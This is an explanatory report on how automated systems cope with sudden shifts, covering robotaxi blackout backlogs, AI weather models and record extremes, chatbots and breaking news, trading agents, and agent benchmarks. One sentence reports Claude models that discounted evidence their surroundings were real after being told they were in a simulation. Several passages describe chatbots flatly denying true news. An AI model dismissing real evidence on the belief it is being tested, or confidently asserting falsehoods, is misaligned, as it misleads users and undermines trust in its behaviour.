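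Staffing this way is efficient on ordinary days, but it can leave less spare capacity for a crisis. Suppose the software in the example improves until the cars make only 100 requests an hour, so the company halves its staff, leaving enough people to answer 300 an hour. On a normal day the cars get answers as quickly as before. But if a blackout still produces 900 requests an hour, the backlog reaches 600 after an hour, and a new request waits two hours instead of 30 minutes. Better software might also send fewer requests during a blackout, but the company can't tell from ordinary days whether it does.

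### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated systems can also make a shock worse by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report published that September by the two federal agencies that regulate shares and futures, an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

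High-speed trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. The price fell further until the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover. The exchange disputed the importance of the fund's order, which was a small part of that day's trading.

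The fund's program followed its designers' instructions. A backtest could easily have missed the danger, because the trading volume in old records stays the same however much the program sells. Testers would need a simulated market in which other programs respond to each sale to reveal the danger. Driverless cars need the same kind of test, because replaying recorded traffic past a stopped car doesn't show the jam that builds up behind it.

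### What has changed since the blackout

Waymo described two changes in its filing. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example with 600 answers an hour, cutting off the surge after ten minutes would leave 50 requests waiting instead of 300. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information, so they request fewer confirmations.

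The second change addresses the cause of the backlog, but it also removes a human check from many crossings when traffic is unusual. Waymo would need to test separately whether its cars cross just as safely without that check.

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, partly to carry out an earlier law. Since 1 July, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* has required companies to certify that their staff answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request, and describe what happens if a car loses its connection to remote staff. The DMV can reduce the size of a company's fleet or restrict where it drives.

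The 30-second limit applies to emergency services, not to requests from the cars. A company's certificate also doesn't show that the company can meet the limit during a blackout, when many calls arrive together. The city had asked for a stronger check, in which regulators would require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet and make companies test those plans in joint exercises with public agencies.

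When Waymo applied to serve more of California, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked in May 2026 how it protects passengers during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams and procedures, and the staff approved the expansion in August (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that the safety of cars on public roads was a matter for the DMV. The staff reviewed Waymo's written description of its procedures but did not test them.

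Other events have since affected many of Waymo's cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars idling in the gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The mayor then asked the state to require proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents. The mayor also cited reports that the controls that let emergency workers move the cars had not worked as designed (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

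### What a fleet test has to simulate

A test of the whole fleet needs one event that affects many cars and one pool of staff to help them. Testers could put several hundred simulated cars through the same blackout, send all their requests to a single queue, and add cars or dark signals until the waits become too long. This would give the company a limit to compare with the worst event it expects. The company would have to repeat the test as the fleet grows, because twice as many cars in the same blackout could send twice as many requests.

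The simulation should have no more staff than would really be on duty, and they should face all the work the event creates. In December, that work included calls from dispatchers and the recovery of stranded cars. Hospitals reached a similar limit in 2020, when sepsis alerts increased during a staff shortage.

A simulation can't show how quickly managers will notice a problem and act. On 20 December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. A company could measure this delay by sending a surge of artificial requests to its real staff without warning the managers. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined emergency. This is cheaper and can settle who has the authority to stop the service, but it doesn't test the queue under load.

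The test needs a separate part for lost communications. Waymo told Senator Markey that a car without a connection to remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, and that if one of its four support centres fails, the others take over its work. But Waymo attributed the delays on 20 December to the number of requests, not to broken connections. A test should therefore include both late and missing replies from remote staff, since a car may respond differently to each.

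The test should also cut off many cars at once. A single car can probably find somewhere to pull over, but several hundred cars looking for space on the same streets may block them. Sending the cars back to a depot may not help if the depot has no power, as happened to Waymo that afternoon.

Testing these problems one at a time could miss the worst case. The city's filing discusses a possible major earthquake, which could start fires and damage the roads that emergency vehicles and evacuees need. If the earthquake also cut power and mobile networks, the cars would need the most help when the staff could not reach them.

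## Can a model handle events more extreme than any in its training data?

Driverless cars have never operated in San Francisco during a major earthquake, so their developers have no recordings of one to train on. It is hard to test whether a model can handle an event stronger than any in its training data, because testers need real outcomes to score its predictions. Weather researchers can work around this by leaving past storms out of a model's training data and then asking the model to forecast them.

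Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. AI weather models instead learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather over several decades. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, then use each prediction as the next input until the forecast covers ten days or more. The best AI models are now more accurate on average than physics-based ones and run at least ten thousand times faster.

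A storm more extreme than any in the training data still follows the same physics as every other storm. Researchers can therefore use weather to isolate one part of the problem of sudden shifts, which is how a model handles new situations when the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

Suppose the grocery shop gets 100 orders on a day at 0°C and 10 more for every degree below that. The coldest day in its records was −5°C, with 150 orders. Then a cold snap brings −15°C. A straight-line formula predicts 250 orders. A model made of decision trees predicts about 150, because it treats every colder day like the coldest days in its records. Neural networks, which most AI weather models use, might do either, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

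### Training without the strongest storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it doesn't appear in the records. The experiment is a *withholding test*, which removes all extreme cases from the training data and then checks whether the model can predict them.

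Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) have low air pressure at the centre, and stronger storms have lower pressure. Sun and colleagues took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hPa. This removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the usual five-point scale, and a quarter of the data.

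They then trained an AI weather model called FourCastNet on the rest. They had to train it from scratch because a model that had already learned from strong storms might retain some of that knowledge. Having less data could also make a model worse, so they trained a control on a dataset of the same size that kept every strong storm and left out other moments at random. Two more datasets left out strong storms in only one ocean region. They trained five models on each of the five datasets, from different random starting points. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised chips.

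The test was to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Sun and colleagues defined Category 5 as a pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours in ERA5, whose coarse grid makes storms look weaker than they are.

| Left out of training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About the same |
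| All strong tropical storms | Strengthening nearly stopped at around 980 hPa |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |

Models trained with and without strong storms produced different forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, when its winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day. The models trained with strong storms predicted this intensification about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. The models trained without them predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on these models would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign in the forecasts that they were wrong.

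The models did the same with other storms. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, they predicted the first day of strengthening fairly well, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit of their training data. If it began when the storm was already past that limit, they predicted weakening. The shop's formula for weekly orders similarly kept pulling its forecasts back towards the old average of 100.

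Ordinary tests would have missed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms.

These models' training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, but they came from storms outside the tropics, which get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, and their winds are related to their pressure differently. The examples from outside the tropics therefore did not help the models with tropical cyclones.

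The models that forecast Category 5 storms well seem to have needed examples of strong storms more than accurate physics. In a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Near the storm's centre, the forecasts broke this rule whether or not the training data included strong storms, so better knowledge of physics doesn't explain why these models succeeded.

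The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn similarly, but retraining those repeatedly would take far more computing. The test also required a large jump, from Category 2 storms to Category 5. The models predicted pressures slightly lower than any in their training data, about 980 hPa compared with 988, so they might handle an event that barely breaks the record.

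### Transferring a storm from somewhere else

Keeping strong storms from other oceans in the training data helped a great deal. Models trained without any strong Western Pacific storms still predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm tested in that region. They did about as well as models trained on the full dataset on three of the 13 storms, but worse overall, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from.

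This transfer may explain a surprisingly good forecast for Dubai, which a storm flooded in April 2024. An average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 kilometres across. The highest 12-hour average for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres. Yet *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. Eight days ahead, GraphCast still forecast over 40. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also predicted the event well.

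Dubai had experienced similar wind and similar humidity before, but together they carried more moisture northwards than ever before. Elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, storms of the same type had brought at least as much rain. GraphCast could therefore have learned from those storms, a process Sun and colleagues call *translocation*, or extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai.

To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from local rain or learned from similar storms elsewhere, researchers trained the model further on altered records. These capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 millimetres in 12 hours but left the records for Dubai unchanged. If GraphCast had extrapolated from local rain, its forecast for Dubai should hardly have changed, but it fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. The model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its accuracy on global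 weather barely changed.

However, capping the rain left the storms' winds and moisture in the training records, so GraphCast learned to associate them with too little rain. Removing the storms would have left a gap instead. The result is good evidence that storms elsewhere influence the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast couldn't extrapolate if it had never trained on heavier rain. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out some extrapolation.

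GraphCast also underestimated extremes that were within the range of its training data. For five storms that each brought about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, though its training data included a similar storm with 126 millimetres. This is partly because AI models tend to smooth out small features such as a band of intense rain. A third AI model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 millimetres for Dubai five days ahead but 44 millimetres one day ahead. Both forecasts were for the same event, so its rarity alone can't explain why the earlier one was so low.

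An event that sets a record at one place may still resemble events from other places in the model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes the same point about the label "record-breaking". A tester who wants to measure extrapolation therefore has to look for similar events in the whole training set, not only the local part.

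### How AI models did on thousands of local records

Dubai is a single event, and people may have studied it partly because the forecasts were so good. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every record broken in two test years. They divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into a fine grid and noted the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Measured against these, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These aren't independent events, since one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

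Over all the weather of 2020, the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather predicted wind more accurately than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, at nearly every forecast length. GraphCast and FuXi, but not Pangu-Weather, were also mostly more accurate on temperature. On record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate than all three at almost every forecast length. Its lead was largest for short forecasts and smaller beyond five days.

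The AI models also fell further behind HRES as the weather exceeded the old record by more. If a forecast never rises above the old record and the weather breaks that record by five degrees, the forecast is at least five degrees too low. The AI models behaved much like this. Their errors grew almost in a straight line with the margin, and they forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant regardless of the margin, and it underestimated extreme heat and wind only mildly. The AI models also predicted too few records, and they tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that a forecast is right.

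Choosing events by their outcome can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a forecaster predicts 38°C on many days, and the temperature reaches 36°C on half of them and 40°C on the rest. A tester who looks only at the 40°C days will find every forecast two degrees too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on events for which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Choosing events by outcome also can't easily explain why HRES's lead was largest for short forecasts, where the outcome is least uncertain.

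Many of these records were not extreme by global standards. A record temperature for January may be ordinary in May, or a few hundred kilometres to the south. So the AI models had many examples of similar temperatures to learn from, though not always with the same physical cause, and they still fell short. Transfer from other seasons and places evidently works for some events, but it is unreliable.

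The AI models in this comparison give a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimise the squared error. When the outcome is uncertain, a model minimises this error by predicting the average of the possible outcomes, which flattens peaks. Newer models avoid this by producing an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts that together represent the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these models would have the same trouble with record-breaking events, but didn't test them.

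### Predicting where a storm will go

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer models on tropical cyclones by measuring how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where a storm went. FGN, a model from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, beat it on 78%. Both also located the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately.

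The 41 storms exclude 12 for which too few forecasts contained a recognisable match. The exclusion probably doesn't explain FGN's lead, because over all 53 storms its forecasts contained the right storm more often than the physics-based ones did (79% against 66%). But Chalumeau and colleagues chose only storms that had reached hurricane strength, so the comparison doesn't penalise a model for forecasting storms that never formed.

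FGN still underestimated peak wind, especially early in the forecast, and by about as much as GenCast did. The physics-based ensemble was closer, with an average error below 10%.

A model can forecast a cyclone's track well and still extrapolate poorly, because large-scale winds steer the cyclone, and these winds can be ordinary even when the storm is extreme. In the withholding test, the models trained without strong storms predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the other models did, but got their strength badly wrong.

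A storm's path can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did poorly on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. So an average score for tracks, like an average score for weather, may hide poor performance on rare events.

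The weak winds in the forecasts probably come partly from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and FGN and GenCast forecast storms about as strong as those in ERA5. This happened even though developers had trained both models further on more recent data with stronger storms. The models did reproduce how wind speed rises as pressure falls.

Better data can help a lot. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same kind as FGN on both global weather and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American physics-based model, a gain about as large as physics-based models had made in ten years. Its five-day forecasts of storm position had an average error of 230 kilometres,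 compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

This was a fair backtest because the model used for each test year was trained only on earlier years. Those years contained many strong storms, so it wasn't a withholding test. The result therefore fits Sun and colleagues' finding that an AI model can forecast violent storms well if it has trained on good examples of them. Physics-based models also remained useful. An average of the existing wind forecasts was better than the new model alone at long range, and combining the two improved on the existing average for forecasts up to five days ahead.

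### Generating storms like the ones withheld

To test flood defences, a planner needs to know what a very bad storm could look like, not which storm will come next. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues built a model for this purpose, StormGen, described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026). It takes a description of the kind of storm wanted and the first hours of rain from a real storm, and generates many possible continuations.

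Tsao and colleagues tested StormGen on rainfall in southeast Texas. They withheld from training 96 stretches of storm with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. StormGen then generated 32 continuations from the start of each one. For a typical withheld storm, 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak rainfall. This share didn't fall systematically for the more severe storms.

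StormGen's task was easier than the extrapolation that FourCastNet failed at. Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, though not how long or intense the real one had been, while FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme. The withheld storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, so StormGen may sometimes have needed only to combine a duration and an intensity that had each occurred separately in its training data.

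The generated storms also tend to be too long and too wet. StormGen produced 64 continuations from a single hour of Harvey's rain. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours for two Houston watersheds was 268 millimetres, about 60% more than the 168 in the reference data, although the reference value was within the range of the 64 storms. This bias is acceptable for imagining a bad storm, but it would mislead an engineer who needs to know how often such a storm will occur. Tsao and colleagues recommend correcting it before using StormGen to estimate frequency.

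### What does not carry over to pandemics

AI weather models benefit from physics that is the same everywhere and every year, even when the climate is different. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) ran ten-day forecasts starting on every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated, much warmer 2049. Sun and colleagues, in their cyclone paper, describe the models' short-term accuracy under such climate change as relatively robust.

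A pandemic can change the relationships between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts, which is called concept shift. The airline's customers behaved differently in 2020 than in 2019, not just more extremely, so training on more of the earlier bookings would probably not have kept its model accurate.

A model may still be able to apply some of what it learned from other events. Shoppers also empty the shelves before a hurricane, so a grocery model trained on many regions might handle the first week of panic buying better than one trained on a single quiet town. But shelves usually fill up again within days or weeks after a hurricane, so a model that had learned this would forecast a recovery too early. The low-pressure storms outside the tropics were misleading in a similar way, because they had familiar values but a different cause.

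Weather forecasters also have a trusted alternative to the AI model, a physics-based model they can run beside it. They can simulate storms that have never happened, as *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) did by slightly altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes. Economists have structural models, but these are a much less reliable substitute and mostly missed the 2008 crisis.

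A withholding test is also harder to interpret outside physics. Suppose a bank removes 2008 from its training data and asks a model to predict that year's defaults. If the model fails, it may be unable to extrapolate to such a deep recession, or borrowers may have started to behave differently. The test alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which require different fixes.

A model that extrapolates well can make larger errors than one that doesn't when the relationship it learned changes. In the cold snap, the straight-line formula forecast 250 orders and the decision trees 150. The formula is right if customers keep behaving as they did on milder days. But if ice stops the delivery vans at −15°C and the shop can take only 20 orders, the formula is wrong by 230 and the decision trees by 130.

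## What do language models do when the world changes after their training?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous collection of text that ends at a date called the *training cutoff*. People may go on using the model for a year or more, but nothing that happens in that time changes what it learned.

The correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" was Francis until he died in April 2025, and became Leo XIV when the cardinals elected him that May. For a model trained before then, this was a sudden concept shift, meaning that the question stayed the same but its correct answer changed.

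Developers can partly make up for the cutoff by giving the model current text along with the question. Suppose the shop runs a chatbot whose training ended in June, and pasta rationing starts in September. When a customer asks to order three packets, the chatbot agrees because its training predates the rationing. If the shop attaches its current rules to every question, the chatbot can use the one-packet limit stated there and answer correctly without retraining. For questions that nobody prepared for, a search tool can supply current text by fetching web pages and adding them to the model's input.

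Giving a system web search is much faster than waiting for new training data. But it works only if the system searches, finds up-to-date pages, and follows them where they contradict its training.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that credible reporting didn't support the question's premise and that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that the chatbots from Google and Anthropic did better.

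The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) describes a test that an Indian news site ran with its own questions. A dash in the table means no reported result.

| Chatbot | *Wired*, hours after the capture | Tow Center, 5 January | Republic World, published 5 January |
|---|---|---|---|
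| ChatGPT | Denied it | Confirmed it | Cast doubt on it, later called it fictitious |
| Perplexity | Denied it | – | Confirmed it |
| Gemini (Google) | Answered correctly | – | Confirmed it |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Answered correctly | – | – |
| Grok (xAI) | – | – | Confirmed it |

All five could search the web, so the training cutoff alone can't explain the denials. The version of ChatGPT that *Wired* used had a cutoff in September 2024, and OpenAI probably didn't retrain it in the two days before the Tow Center got the right answer. CJR blames how the systems choose when to search. Searching costs money and slows the answer down, so routing software selects which questions need it, and the companies don't disclose how. If the software wrongly classifies a question as answerable from the training data, the model never receives the news. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged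 the question as likely fraud, so it used less computing power on the answer.

Searching didn't always help, though. In Republic World's test, ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but still treated them as speculation. Later it answered that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president, although he had returned to office seven months before that version's cutoff, which Republic World gives as the end of August 2025. This may be because much more of the training text came from the years before his return. A cutoff is the latest date a model's training data covers, and the model's knowledge of earlier events can still be out of date.

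Each of these results comes from a single conversation, and ChatGPT's answers varied from one test to the next. The results show that the failure happens, but not how often or how the chatbots compare. To measure either, testers would have to ask each chatbot many questions, many times each, in the first hours after several different events.

### When should a model believe its sources?

In a larger study in the spring and summer of 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot gave to news questions. About a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). That figure includes invented facts as well as outdated ones, so it does not measure how often recent changes caused errors.

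EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer from May 2025 in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope, although the source it cited had the correct information. Copilot and Gemini also named Francis when Dutch broadcasters asked them, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster in its coverage of the study's release (RNZ, 2025). In another case, Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It had accurately followed its source, a news article from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024.

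These two mistakes need opposite fixes, because ChatGPT gave its source too little weight, while Copilot relied on a source that was two years old. Training models to follow whatever documents they receive would correct ChatGPT's mistake about the Pope but not Copilot's mistake about NATO.

A simple calculation shows why some doubt is reasonable. Suppose that, based on its training, a model gives a claim like "the United States has captured a foreign president" a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and that a news report of such a capture is 100 times as likely to appear if the capture happened as if it didn't. By Bayes' theorem, one report raises the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, or a probability of about 9%. A second, independent report raises it to 91%, and a third to 99.9%. It may therefore be sensible for a model to doubt the claim after one report, but a model that still doubts it after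 three is ignoring strong evidence. Three articles that copied the same original count as only one report.

A chatbot without search results should say that it can't know about recent events, so "That didn't happen" was a bad answer even for a model with no access to the news.

A fair test of this needs false claims as well as true ones. If testers ask only about surprising events that really happened, a chatbot that agrees with everything gets a perfect score. Testers could ask each question without a document, then with an accurate one, an outdated one and a fabricated one, and record when the answer changes. The broadcasters' study didn't vary the documents this way, so it can't show how much weight the assistants usually give to a source.

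### Trading in rising and falling markets

A language model can also work as an *agent*, taking a series of actions through software tools instead of answering one question. Stock trading is a natural test for agents because conditions keep changing, profit is easy to measure, and results can be compared with a simple baseline of buying shares at the start and holding them.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 language models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks. Every trading day from 3 March to 30 June 2025, each model received prices, company data and recent news, then decided what to buy or sell. The researchers chose these months because they came after the models' training cutoffs.

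Holding equal amounts of all 20 stocks earned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 agents did better, and the best earned 2.5%. These differences are small compared with the luck involved. Kimi-K2, the agent with the best overall ranking, averaged 1.9%, but its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The simulation also left out trading costs.

The researchers then compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August). Every agent earned less than the baseline in the falling market and more in the rising one. GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first, so a tester who tried only one of these periods could have chosen the wrong model for the other. But the 13 agents traded the same stocks in the same months, so their results are closer to one observation of each kind of market than to 13.

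*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over a longer period and found less favourable results. Earlier studies had tried the agents on a handful of famous stocks for about six months. FinMem's developers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla shares. When Li and colleagues repeated that test over the same months, FinMem gained 5% with one language model and 20% with another. Both results were still much better than holding Tesla shares, which lost 20%.

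The FINSABER test covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. Leaving these companies out would make any strategy look better, because those that remain are mostly successes. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5%, and FinMem lost slightly.

To compare market conditions, Li and colleagues called a year a "bull" year if the S&P 500 share index rose by at least 20% and a "bear" year if it fell by at least 20%. They used the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return in excess of a safe investment's return, divided by how much the returns fluctuate.

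| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents took too little risk when prices rose and too much when prices fell. ARIMA, a decades-old statistical forecasting method, had a positive ratio in both kinds of year. However, the bear-market figures come from very few years, because the index fell past the threshold in 2008 and narrowly missed it in 2022.

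The agents ran on GPT-4o and similar models, whose training data probably included accounts of most of these years. This flaw in FINSABER's backtest should have helped the agents, but they still did worse than a buy-and-hold strategy.

Both studies found that agents did worse than a passive investor when the market fell. Their results differ for rising markets, perhaps because StockBench used newer models, or because four months of gains in 2025 were unusual. Neither study measures the effect of a sudden shift separately. StockBench's falling-market period includes the plunge after the American tariff announcement of 2 April 2025, but it reports a single return for the whole four months. Scoring the days after the announcement separately would show whether the agents sold too late, bought too early or had already fallen behind in March.

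### Changing the game without warning

Researchers had worked out a method for isolating the moment of change before language-model agents became common. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. Its teams built programs for games and simulators, including versions of Monopoly and Minecraft. Each program played a series of ordinary games until the evaluators, without warning, changed something, such as a rule or how an object behaved. The change stayed in place for the remaining games. The Monopoly house rules and the swapped keys of NovGrid, described at the start, belong to the same line of research.

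The evaluators recorded whether the program noticed the change, how far its performance fell and how long it took to recover. An average score alone doesn't show whether a program recovered. Suppose two programs each win 80% of their games before a change and 60% on average over the next 100. One may have dropped to 20%, learned the new rules and returned to 80% after 33 games, while the other dropped to 60% and stayed there.

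Keeping the change secret from the program also matters, because one that expects a new rule in game 50 can start looking for it then. The evaluators know when the change came, so they can count any earlier alarm as false.

### Changes in the middle of a task

Newer benchmarks apply a similar idea to office and household tasks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Unlike in most earlier benchmarks, events happen even if the agent does nothing, and time passes while the model works out its next step. In one task, the user plans to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The agent has to notice the friend's reply when it arrives and revise the plan.

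On one benchmark, GPT-5, set to reason at length, completed 69% of the tasks that required a long series of actions but only 40% of those that required adapting to new events. Some of this gap may come from differences in the tasks' difficulty. Another part of the benchmark disrupts existing tasks with random tool failures, changes to the form of tools' inputs, and irrelevant messages. GPT-5 completed 35% of these, compared with an average of 48% across the five ordinary categories. People could solve every task, though they took longer than the models.

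Tasks with deadlines were the hardest, and GPT-5 completed none of them. When the researchers stopped the clock while the model generated its answers, it completed 34%, so slowness accounts for about a third of the failures. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 met 5% of the deadlines but did much worse on nearly everything else. After a sudden change, the reasoning that helps an agent work out what has changed also uses up the time it has to respond.

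*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models on the same benchmark. The table compares these scores with the older ones from Froger and colleagues, in percent of tasks completed.

| Type of task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 79.6 | 96.2 | 57.7 | 92.8 |
| Long series of actions | 69.2 | 79.4 | 39.2 | 78.6 |
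| Adapting to new events | 40.4 | 55.0 | 17.5 | 45.9 |
| Meeting deadlines | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Both model families got much better at adapting to new events, by 15 and 28 percentage points. One hardly improved at meeting deadlines, and the other got worse. The scores come from two papers that may have used different settings, but any such difference is unlikely to explain gains as large as Gemini's.

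Current models have little room to improve on some tests of changing conditions. In CostBench, an agent must plan travel as cheaply as possible while prices, preferences or available tools change. GPT-5.5 completed 95% of the tasks at the lowest possible cost. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 90% of the tasks but spent far more than necessary, and a fifth of its tool calls were invalid.

How well agents cope depends heavily on whether they get any signal of the change. ToolMaze, another benchmark in the same paper, breaks the tools an agent relies on, so that they return either an error message or a wrong result that looks normal. Either problem can be temporary or permanent.

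| What goes wrong | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-5.5, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 70% |
| Error message, temporary | 47% | 67% |
| Error message, permanent | 34% | 27% |
| Wrong result, temporary | 9% | 17% |
| Wrong result, permanent | 12% | 14% |

A temporary tool error barely lowers GPT-5.5's performance, because the model can try again. When it has to find another way to do the task, it completes only about a quarter of tasks, fewer than GPT-4o does, and it completes even fewer when nothing indicates a problem. Testing only temporary errors would therefore make it seem better at handling broken tools than it is. Calling a tool twice and comparing the results should expose many temporary faults, but an agent can catch a tool that is wrong in the same way every time only by checking against another source.

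In September 2026, Anthropic described a related failure in which the mistaken belief came from a model's instructions. Some of its Claude models were told that their surroundings were a simulation, and they discounted evidence that those surroundings were real.

Training on tasks that change partway through helps, at least for small models. Yang and colleagues added events to existing tasks, such as another customer booking the hotel room that the agent had just found. To make sure that an event mattered, they could check that the old solution now failed and that an adapted one succeeded. They then trained small models on 2,095 successful attempts by a larger model. The smallest model completed 70% of CostBench's tasks after training, up from 3%. Much of this gain may come from better tool use in general, because the same model also improved on ToolMaze when nothing went wrong, from 43%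 to 53%.

Training helped less with the changes that were hardest to notice. The largest of the small models, with nine billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), improved its score from 8% to 15% on temporary wrong results but stayed at 10% on permanent ones. Its score for adapting to new events in Gaia2 rose from zero to 2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may not have included these kinds of change.

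## How are stress scenarios built from past shocks, expert judgement and altered data?

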